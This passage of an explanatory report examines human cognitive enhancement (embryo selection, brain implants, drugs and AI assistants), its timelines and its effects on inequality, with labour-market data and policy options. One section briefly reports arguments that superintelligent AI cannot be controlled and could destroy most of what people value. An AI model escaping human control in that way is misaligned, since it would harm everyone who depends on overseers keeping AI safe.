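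Bostrom's forecasts in *Superintelligence* (2014) have held up better. He thought it implausible that any chemical could greatly raise a healthy person's intelligence, and he doubted implants would help healthy people much. He expected genetic selection to be the strongest biological method, but to matter mainly in the second half of the century because children take decades to grow up. He calculated that choosing from ten embryos with an ideal genetic test would add about 11.5 IQ points. Choosing with Herasight's genetic score, which went on sale about a decade later, is supposed to add 7.3 points.

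Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google, has made the boldest predictions about linking brains to computers. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said that in the 2030s devices the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect it to the cloud. He repeated the date in a 2024 talk, according to NAB Amplify. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still expects merging with AI to make people millions of times more intelligent by about 2045.

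Kurzweil's dates haven't passed, so they can't be checked yet, but he bases them on the falling price of computing, and brain implants have improved far more slowly. He calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Over roughly the same period, the number of electrodes on a single implant rose about tenfold, from 96 in the first BrainGate trial to about 1,000 in Neuralink's device. At that rate, a doubling every six years, an implant with a million electrodes would arrive in the 2080s. Kurzweil's tiny devices would be a different technology, but nobody has put anything like them into a person.

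Current expert forecasts lie between these two paces. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation that collects researchers' expectations, forecasts on its cognitive enhancement page that implants will have 10,000 electrodes within about five years and up to 50,000 within ten. It expects implants with millions of electrodes, which could enhance healthy people, in about 25 years. To meet that last forecast, engineers would have to double the number of electrodes more than twice as fast as they have so far.

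### What fast AI progress would change

AI could speed up this work by helping scientists find drug targets, design molecules, interpret brain recordings and plan trials. The gain depends on how much of the total time these tasks take. The Office of Science and Technology put the time needed to develop and approve a drug at about ten years. If four of those years went into research and six into trials and review, AI that made the research ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years. Better choice of targets could save more, because companies would waste fewer trials on drugs like iclepertin. But AI can't shorten a trial that has to run for two years to check whether a benefit lasts that long, or the time a child takes to grow up.

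Forecasters have recently begun to expect advanced AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, the American research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

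The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

A forecast that moves this far in three months could move again. The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

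The exact year in the AI forecast makes little difference to human enhancement. A child whose parents choose an embryo this month will be born in 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. Even if the forecast is 15 years too early, AI would outperform top experts before that child finished school. Scott Alexander's estimate of what an extra IQ point earns assumes that intelligence will still raise pay throughout a career that might end around 2090. That may not hold if AI does most mental work by then. The child might still benefit from understanding more, making better decisions and being harder to mislead, but nobody knows how to put a price on those gains.

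Adults who wait 25 years for an implant to help them do better at work would give up the larger gains that AI assistants already offer, and companies release better assistants every few months.

Enhancement would matter more if AI progress slowed a great deal. Governments could choose to slow it, and some people who want them to do so want to use the extra time to make humans smarter.

### Making people smarter before superintelligent AI

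Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who proposed connecting areas of the brain by wire, thinks superintelligent AI would destroy most of what people value unless its makers first solve some very hard problems. He believes many of these are philosophical, such as how to specify what goals an AI should have, and that today's people can't solve them in the few decades he thinks are available. He therefore wants to create many people whose mental ability is seven standard deviations above average.

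That is far beyond any known person. On a bell curve, about eight people alive today would be six standard deviations above average, and only about one person in 780 billion would be seven above. No IQ test can measure ability at that level, so it is a guess that such people could solve the problems, or that a human brain can work that well.

Benson-Tilsen prefers to change the genes of future children, using cells that scientists have selected or edited before conception. He notes that published genetic scores explain about 12% of the differences in IQ, a correlation of roughly one third. Raising a child's score by ten standard deviations would then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That would take an average child to 150, short of his target of 205. The rest would have to come from better scores, stronger selection or parents who are already exceptionally able. He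 is much less hopeful about adults, and thinks gene editing could add at most two or three standard deviations to an adult brain. He also thinks researchers should not spend much effort on methods that add only a few points, because he sees no sign that they lead to methods with larger effects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California hold a similar view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI and call for an international agreement to stop companies from building one. They see making people smarter as one of the better ways to use the time it would provide.

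The main objection is that the children would take too long to grow up. If biologists solved every remaining technical problem by 2035, the first children would be born in 2036, turn 20 in 2056 and finish their research training around 2060. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers more than 30 years before that. Benson-Tilsen accepts that his route is slow but says there is probably enough time. He also argues that delaying AI helps only if people use the delay to find a way out.

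His plan therefore depends on an agreement that holds for more than 30 years, and enforcing it would get harder over time. If computing power keeps getting cheaper at the rate Kurzweil describes, an AI system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $90,000 in under 20 years, and far more governments, companies and criminals could afford to break the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the agreement should also control the production and use of advanced chips, which would slow the fall in price for cheaters.

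Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Many of the people developing the most advanced systems are already exceptionally able, and that hasn't led them to stop. Supporters of enhancement expect that much greater intelligence would make the danger easier to see, but evidence from people within the normal human range can't show whether they're right.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no method comes close to the gains Benson-Tilsen thinks are necessary. Before 2030, safety researchers can get a large improvement only from AI assistants, which would mean relying on the same kind of system whose safety they are trying to establish.

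## Whether the gains would narrow or widen inequality

Cheap measures that correct a deficiency, such as iodised salt, narrow inequality. Embryo selection would widen it as long as only richer families could afford it. The effect of AI assistants is less clear. They narrowed the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers on most of the tasks researchers have tested, but richer and better-educated people use AI more, and people who do better work with it may not earn more.

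### Why the gains might spread

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that people have enhanced their minds for thousands of years, with writing, numbers and, more recently, computers. Early users had an advantage, but the tools eventually spread. He expects drugs or genetic methods that make people more productive to spread in a similar way. Governments benefit from a more productive workforce, so they have a reason to pay for them, as they do for schools and vaccines.

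Julian Savulescu, who argued that parents should choose the child with the best prospects, adds that nature is already unfair. Some people are born with much less ability than others, and refusing to develop enhancements does nothing for them. A government could instead offer an enhancement first to those who have least.

Bostrom and Sandberg stress that one person's intelligence can help other people. A scientist who develops a vaccine, for example, protects even people who could never have developed it themselves.

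This optimistic case assumes that weaker performers gain more, prices fall, governments are willing to pay, and much of the benefit reaches other people.

### Why the gains might divide people

The best-known warning is in *Remaking Eden* (1997), by the Princeton molecular biologist Lee Silver. The book describes an imaginary United States in 2350, where a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry artificial genes that their families have bought over many generations. The rest, the "Naturals", do the low-paid work. The two classes rarely marry each other and are on the way to becoming separate species.

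In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on the belief that all humans share the same basic nature. He worries that this belief would become harder to defend if some families could breed better abilities into their children.

Michael Sandel, a philosopher at Harvard, worries in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) that enhancement could weaken solidarity. Successful people who know that their talents are partly luck have a reason to share with those who were less lucky. If they came to see their talents as something their families had chosen and paid for, they might feel they owed other people less. Sandel doesn't think unequal access is the main problem, because a government could subsidise enhancement.

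Gordon and Seth describe how brain implants could keep widening the gap between rich and poor. Wealthy people would buy the first devices, think better, earn more and buy better devices. The usual reply is that prices will fall, as they did for mobile phones. Gordon and Seth answer that many people still don't own a laptop, and that the first group might move ahead so quickly that cheaper implants never let the others catch up.

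### The richest fifth and everyone else

Suppose the richest fifth of parents all choose the best of ten embryos, and each child gains the 7.3 IQ points that Herasight's genetic score predicts. If children from all families would otherwise have the same average IQ, the richest fifth's children would average 7.3 points (0.49 standard deviations) higher than everyone else's. About 6.5% of them would score above 130, compared with 2.3% of other children, so the richest fifth would have about 42% of all the children above 130, instead of 20%.

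In reality, the groups start with different average IQs. If parents' income and children's IQ correlate at about 0.3, children from the poorest fifth of families average roughly 94 and those from the richest fifth roughly 106. The table compares embryo selection by the richest fifth with a measure that helps only the poorest fifth, such as removing lead from their homes. Each adds 7.3 IQ points for a fifth of all children.

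| | Poorest fifth | Middle three fifths | Richest fifth | National average | Gap between richest and poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 94 | 100 | 106 | 100 | 12 |
| Richest fifth select embryos | 94 | 100 | 113.3 | 101.5 | 19.3 |
| Poorest fifth are freed from a harm | 101.3 | 100 | 106 | 101.5 | 4.7 |

The national average rises by the same amount either way, but the gap between richest and poorest grows by more than half in one case and shrinks by more than half in the other. Embryo selection would cost about $36,000 per child at American prices, since ten embryos would usually take two IVF cycles, while adding nutrients to food costs $0.18 per person a year.

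The table's figure for embryo selection is an upper estimate. The gain falls to about 5.3 IQ points, or 0.35 standard deviations, after accounting for embryos that never lead to a birth. The estimate also assumes that a fifth of all parents use IVF, far more than do now. Most couples who can conceive without IVF would probably refuse it, even if they were rich.

Silver's classes would take longer to form. If the same families selected embryos for three generations and had children only with one another, their lead would grow by 7.3 points per generation, reaching about 22 points after roughly 90 years, provided the score kept working equally well. If they had children with people from unselected families, each child would inherit on average only half of the selected parent's advantage. Two classes would therefore form only if the price stayed high for a century and the rich almost never had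 children with anyone else.

A fall in price would not by itself erase an early lead. If everyone began selecting embryos in the third generation, all children would gain the same amount from then on, and the families who started first would stay ahead. Marriage between the groups would slowly close the gap.

The other half of the feedback loop, in which extra ability brings extra money, looks weaker. Scott Alexander estimates that each IQ point is worth $670 a year, which makes 7.3 points worth about $4,900 a year. The richest fifth of American households average well over $200,000 in income, so the gain would add about 2%. Rich families already pass on far larger advantages through money, schools and contacts.

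### Testing the optimistic assumptions

Several of the methods seem to help weaker performers more. People with poor memories improved most in the implant trials, and some drug studies found the same pattern. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, cite studies in which modafinil did less for people with high IQs, and methylphenidate impaired working memory in people whose working memory was already good. If that holds up, rich and successful people who took these drugs to get further ahead might gain nothing.

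Embryo selection doesn't follow this pattern, because the predicted gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score, and neither favours disadvantaged parents. Herasight's score is less accurate for people without European ancestry, so selection could widen the gap between ancestry groups even if it were free.

Prices fall quickly for things that factories or computers produce, such as modafinil and chatbots. They fall much more slowly when skilled people must spend hours on each customer, as in IVF. Reading an embryo's DNA may become very cheap, but parents would still need to pay for the IVF. Brain implants have the same problem because each one needs a surgical team.

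Governments have paid for expensive improvements before, most obviously schools. But paying for a method doesn't ensure that people use it, as the low uptake of cochlear implants shows.

### How much of the benefit is positional

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in the 1970s for something whose value to its owner depends on others not having it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places at a medical school. If every applicant gains 5 IQ points, the same 100 people get in. No family has gained an advantage, but one that refused the enhancement would have fallen behind, so families could feel forced to pay for it.

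If all new doctors were a little more able, patients might benefit even if none of the doctors gained an edge over the others. Intelligence is partly useful in itself and partly a way to get ahead of other people, and the balance depends on what people do with it. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since 1948 had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. An enhanced inventor could therefore help many people who were not enhanced, while an enhanced lawyer who wins more lawsuits mostly takes money from the other side.

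If half of Alexander's $670 comes from beating rivals to better jobs, an extra point for everyone would raise the average person's pay by only $335 a year. The benefits that one person's intelligence brings to others would raise that figure, but nobody has a good estimate of either effect. Some gains, such as understanding a medical diagnosis or spotting a fraud, don't come at anyone's expense.

### Why equal work with AI may not mean equal pay

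In the Argentine office experiment, AI closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. Cruces and colleagues caution that the effect on jobs and pay also depends on how firms divide up the work, who adopts AI and how the labour market adjusts.

Suppose 100 people in a city can write good grant applications, and each application earns them $500. AI then lets another 900 people write equally good ones. With ten times as many people offering the service, the price might fall to $100. The original writers then earn $400 less per application, the newcomers gain a little, and the charities that buy applications gain a lot. If the charities start using the AI themselves, only the company that sells it earns money from the skill.

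According to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a tool can raise specialists' pay if it takes over the easier parts of a job and leaves the expert parts. If it makes the expert parts easy, more people can compete for the work, which can lower pay. Satellite navigation had this effect on taxi driving, because drivers no longer needed to memorise a city's streets.

The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. On online freelancing sites, demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while studies in Denmark found effects on workers of less than 1%. The American result complicates the case that AI will narrow inequality, because novices often gain most from an AI assistant on a given task but need to be hired to benefit at work.

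*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the pay premium for education in the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI with that in the quarter least exposed. In the most exposed occupations, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% higher pay before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, that premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. Someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague would have earned about 35% more before and about 32% more after.

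An extra year of experience also became worth about 0.26 points more for people with three years of experience, and 0.12 points less for people with 25. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think AI competes with knowledge people can learn from books, and makes judgment learned on the job more valuable, except where the job itself has changed. They found no similar break at the start of the pandemic, which makes it less likely that they picked up a general shift in the labour market. But years since leaving school are only a rough measure of experience, and the occupations may have changed for reasons other than AI.

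A smaller reward for schooling narrows the pay gap between more and less educated people in the same kind of job. The less educated aren't necessarily better off, though, because estimated pay losses were larger in occupations more exposed to AI.

Chinese data show a similar levelling. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the wage gain from working in an AI-exposed job shrinks as education rises, and becomes a loss in the most competitive parts of the job market. The paper suggests this is because AI makes applicants look more alike, so skilled people find it harder to stand out.

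### How a gap can shrink and then grow

Experiments with today's AI may also be a poor guide to the effects of tomorrow's. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, counted ten recent studies of AI at work. Seven, including studies of legal work, advertising copy and taxi driving, found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers. The other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, found that it widened the gap. Their model explains how both results can be right and how one can turn into the other.

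In the simplest version, a job consists of two tasks, say drafting reports and dealing with clients, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two. A weaker worker with a skill of 4 at both tasks produces 4, and a stronger worker with a skill of 9 at both produces 9. Both then get access to an AI that can draft reports but can't deal with clients, and each uses it only if it drafts better than they do.

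| AI's drafting skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 |

As long as the AI drafts no better than the stronger worker, only the weaker one benefits, and the gap in their output shrinks. Once it drafts better than both, both use it, and their output differs only because the stronger worker is better with clients. That worker then gains more from each improvement in the AI, so the gap grows and eventually exceeds its original size.

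Whether inequality has risen depends on whether one measures the ratio or the difference between workers' output. The stronger worker produces 2.25 times as much as the weaker one without AI, but only 1.5 times as much with it, however good the AI becomes. Benzell and Myers measure the difference, which grows. If tasks depended more heavily on one another, the ratio would also start rising again.

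The gap can also widen from the start. One doctor may be much better at diagnosis and another better with patients. If the first has the higher output overall, an AI that handles conversations will help that doctor first. Benzell and Myers argue that such differences in strengths are common within a firm, because firms tend to hire people who are about equally productive. In the population as a whole, mental skills usually go together. Maths and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.61 in their data. An experiment inside one company could therefore show the opposite of the effect on a whole country.

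Most experiments so far found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. One proposed explanation is that AI was better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the strongest. AI has since overtaken strong professionals at more tasks, and in a model of this effect, that is when the gap starts to grow. If AI could do every task, all workers in the model would produce the same amount, and their incomes would depend on other things, especially who owned the AI.

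The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, which wasn't true of the Kenyan entrepreneurs. It also keeps the same workers in the same jobs and predicts their output, which is only one influence on their pay.

### Who uses AI now

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they ever used a chatbot, and the share was much higher among people with upper incomes. In the European Union, use differs widely by education, according to official 2025 survey data analysed in Watanabe's *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates use by country from data that Microsoft's own products collect, adjusted for differences between markets.

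| Who used AI | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, ever, February 2026 | 66% (upper income) | 41% (lower income) |
| EU residents aged 16 to 74, in the past three months, 2025 | 49.0% (university or similar) | 22.3% (did not finish upper secondary school) |
| Working-age people worldwide, early 2026 | 27.5% (Global North) | 15.4% (Global South) |

Each row uses a different definition, so figures can be compared only within a row. Age may also explain part of the European gap. In Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, people with the least education used AI more than the overall population, probably because many of them were teenagers still at school. In the United States, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

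Generative AI use differs less by education than internet use did when it was about as common. Watanabe compared each country's AI use in 2025 with its internet use in the year when about the same share of its people were online. In Spain, 38% of people used generative AI in 2025, including 51% of the most educated and 20% of the least educated. In 2003, when 37% of Spaniards were online, the figures were 71% and 15%. Across the 16 countries Watanabe could match, the typical gap was about 29 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet.

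The comparison leaves out most countries where the internet spread early, such as Germany and Sweden. When Watanabe also allowed for rising education levels, the difference between the two technologies shrank to 10 or 11 points. Still, AI seems to be reaching people with little schooling sooner than the internet did, perhaps because many of them already had phones.

Differences between countries are closing more slowly, if at all. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) put AI use at 22.9% in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South in the first half of 2025, a gap of 9.8 points. By early 2026 the gap was 12.1 points. Microsoft says adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North during 2025, but that compares percentage points. In relative terms, use grew by about 8% in both. Northern use has been about 1.75 to 1.8 times Southern use throughout.

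Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or a suitable device, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Language is also a barrier. Even after allowing for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people mainly speak languages with little digital text. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites an estimate that low-income countries, home to roughly 9% of the world's people, accounted for less than 1% of visits to AI websites in March 2024. AI users in poorer countries were more likely than those in richer ones to use it for schoolwork, where it could help them catch up or do their homework for them.

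People with equal access to a chatbot may also have unequal access to AI more broadly. The software firm that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI coding tool. Two months of that spending is more than the average person in a low-income country earns in a year.

### What governments could do

Subsidies work best when price is what stops people. The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, asks whether that is the case with AI. In US Census Bureau data, AI use rises strongly with both income and education, so the gap could come from cost or from differences in schooling. Some chatbots are free, which suggests that cost is only part of the problem. Pew Research Center found that 20% of lower-income Americans had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income Americans. A subsidy would do little for people who haven't heard of chatbots.

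Training might do more. In the trial by Anand and Idan, students who were good at using AI gained far more than others. Giving less experienced learners a simple map of what to study, and in what order, reduced the differences in their results. A school could do this at almost no cost. But in the Tennessee tutoring trial, most children who had a free AI tutor hardly wrote to it.

Publicly funding embryo selection would be a much bigger undertaking. One IVF cycle and a genetic score for each of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States every year would cost about $76 billion a year, at $21,000 each. The predicted gain would be around 3 IQ points per child, after accounting for failed transfers. Millions of women would have to take hormones and have their eggs removed, and richer families could still pay for extra cycles. If the aim were equality, removing lead from poor children's homes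 would be a better use of public money, and it would require no medical treatment.

Bostrom and Sandberg discuss an enhancement licence, which people would get by showing that they understood a method's risks. They recognise that people with low cognitive ability, who may have most to gain, could find the licence hardest to get. Buchanan and his colleagues have proposed a different kind of licence, for companies. An international institute could let other manufacturers produce a patented invention, in return for compensation, if it was spreading too slowly to the poor. That could help with a new drug, whose price depends mainly on the patent. It would help much less with embryo selection or brain implants, where most of the cost is medical care.

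Bans on embryo selection might increase inequality, because they would mostly stop people who can't afford to get around them. Couples in Britain already use a loophole to rank their embryos, and those with enough money can travel to a country where selection is legal.

Mihailov and Savulescu use chess to argue against banning drugs too early. At the 2008 Chess Olympiad, officials treated the grandmaster Vassily Ivanchuk as guilty of doping because he stormed off after a loss instead of giving a urine sample. No study had shown that any drug helped elite players, and the evidence came mostly from ordinary people doing simple laboratory tests. Mihailov and Savulescu recommend monitoring the drugs, as sports authorities do with caffeine, because unjustified rules cast suspicion on innocent people.

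The best reason to ban a cognitive drug is that some rewards are positional, meaning they depend on outperforming other people. A chess tournament has one winner however well everyone plays, so if a drug did work, allowing it would push every player to take it without producing more winners. The same applies to competitive exams, but much less to a surgeon on a night shift, whose patients benefit if the surgeon stays alert. A rule for a particular contest therefore makes more sense than a ban on the drug everywhere.

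### What the public thinks

Most Americans expect brain chips that help people process information faster to increase inequality. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 U.S. adults in November 2021, 57% said widespread use of the chips would widen the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, and 10% said it would narrow the gap. Widespread use would be a bad idea for society according to 56% and a good idea according to 13%, and 20% said they would want a chip themselves.

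People are more open to familiar methods. In a 2023 survey, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans whether they would use several methods to improve a child's chance of getting into a top university if each were safe and free. About 68% said they would probably use a preparation course for the entrance test, 38% would probably choose an embryo by genetic score and 28% would probably edit an embryo's genes. The question was hypothetical, and many who said yes to the embryo methods might change their minds when faced with the hormone treatment and operation that IVF requires.

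Opinions about AI already differ by income. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of upper-income Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of lower-income Americans. Among all adults, 16% expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad.
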